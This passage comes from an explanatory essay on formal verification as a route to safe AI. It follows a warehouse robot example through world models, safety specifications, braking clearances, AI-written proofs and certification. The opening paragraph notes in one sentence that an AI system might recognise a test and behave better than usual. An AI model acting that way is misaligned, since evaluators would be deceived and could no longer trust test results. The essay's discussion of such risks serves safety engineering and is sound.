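The 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing can't give enough confidence in very capable systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

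Since 2024, the verifier has advanced the most visibly. Max Tegmark, a co-author, supervised Yao's thesis. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) mentions Signal Shot, a project to verify a major application from end to end. It attributes much of the new interest in verification to AI coding. People often don't understand the programs that AI agents write, so they need some other reason to trust the code.

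The proofs about the 123 libraries arguably have all three parts of the proposal. Their world model describes a processor and an operating system, and their specification is that the program doesn't crash. But a processor is unusually easy to model because engineers designed it to follow a written manual, and no such manual exists for how people move around a barrel store.

### Whether cheap proofs just move the problem

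The main objection is that proof was never the hardest part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing models and assumptions. In one case they discuss, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, asked a model to formalise some software and received 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. They welcome the result but note that it doesn't show the software is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have some interest in the remaining work being difficult, but the OpenAI files suggest that they are right.

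Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their world model has to cover only effects that matter to the safety specification, and where possible it should assume more danger than really exists. They also allow for several models at once, which is useful when nobody knows which one is right. Suppose the floor of the barrel store may be dry, wet or oily. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, the clearance the robot needs depends on its brakes:

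| Floor | Braking, in metres per second squared | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 | 3 metres |
| Wet | 1 | 6 metres |
| Oily | 0.5 | 12 metres |

If nobody knows how likely the floor is to be oily, the robot has to keep 12 metres away to be safe under every model. If good records show that the floor is oily in 1 encounter in 1,000, the robot could keep 6 metres away, and the verifier could prove that the risk from braking is at most 1 in 1,000. The owner can decide whether to accept that risk.

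I think this is a good reply for physical limits such as speed and braking, where a cautious assumption is easy to state and its drawbacks are easy to see. It is much less convincing for perception. A cautious model of the detector would have to assume that it could miss anyone at any time, and no useful plan could be proved safe under that assumption. A less cautious model would need a limit on how often the detector misses people, and that limit has to come from testing. The proposal also needs definitions of harm for systems that do far more than drive around a store. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, but they cite theoretical proposals and suggest that definitions for particular settings are sometimes possible.

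Engineers can at least test specifications and models before relying on them. In the project with Theorem, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers checked the interpreter against real Python by running more than 1.7 million random programs in both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases. This test was possible because real Python was available for comparison, whereas the barrel robot's rule about people can only be compared with what its owner and the people in the store would want.

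### Which of the five tests each remedy improves

| Remedy | Specification | Trust | Scale | Cost | Certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a tree | No change | Better, if the robot runs the tree | Better for a few measurements, not for images | Lower, if the tree is small | Probably better |
| Synthesis | No change, and it needs a fuller one | Better | Worse | Less checking, more computing | Probably better |
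| AI-written proofs | Little change | Depends on the statement and the model | Much better for ordinary software | Much lower | Unclear |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Makes the gap explicit but doesn't fill it | Better, if the world model is right | Not yet shown for open surroundings | Unknown | Unclear |

A decision tree should suit a certifier better than a neural network because the existing aviation rules make sense when applied to a tree. Engineers can trace each branch to a requirement, and tests that exercise every branch cover every kind of decision the tree makes.

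AI-written proofs are harder to judge. Aviation's DO-333 supplement already lets formal proofs replace some tests, and a certifier who trusts the proof checker's kernel has little reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Nobody could review 600,000 lines of proof by hand anyway. The certifier would instead have to read the specification and the model of the machine, which are far shorter. That might take an afternoon for the barrel robot's planner, but its detector would still lack an adequate specification.
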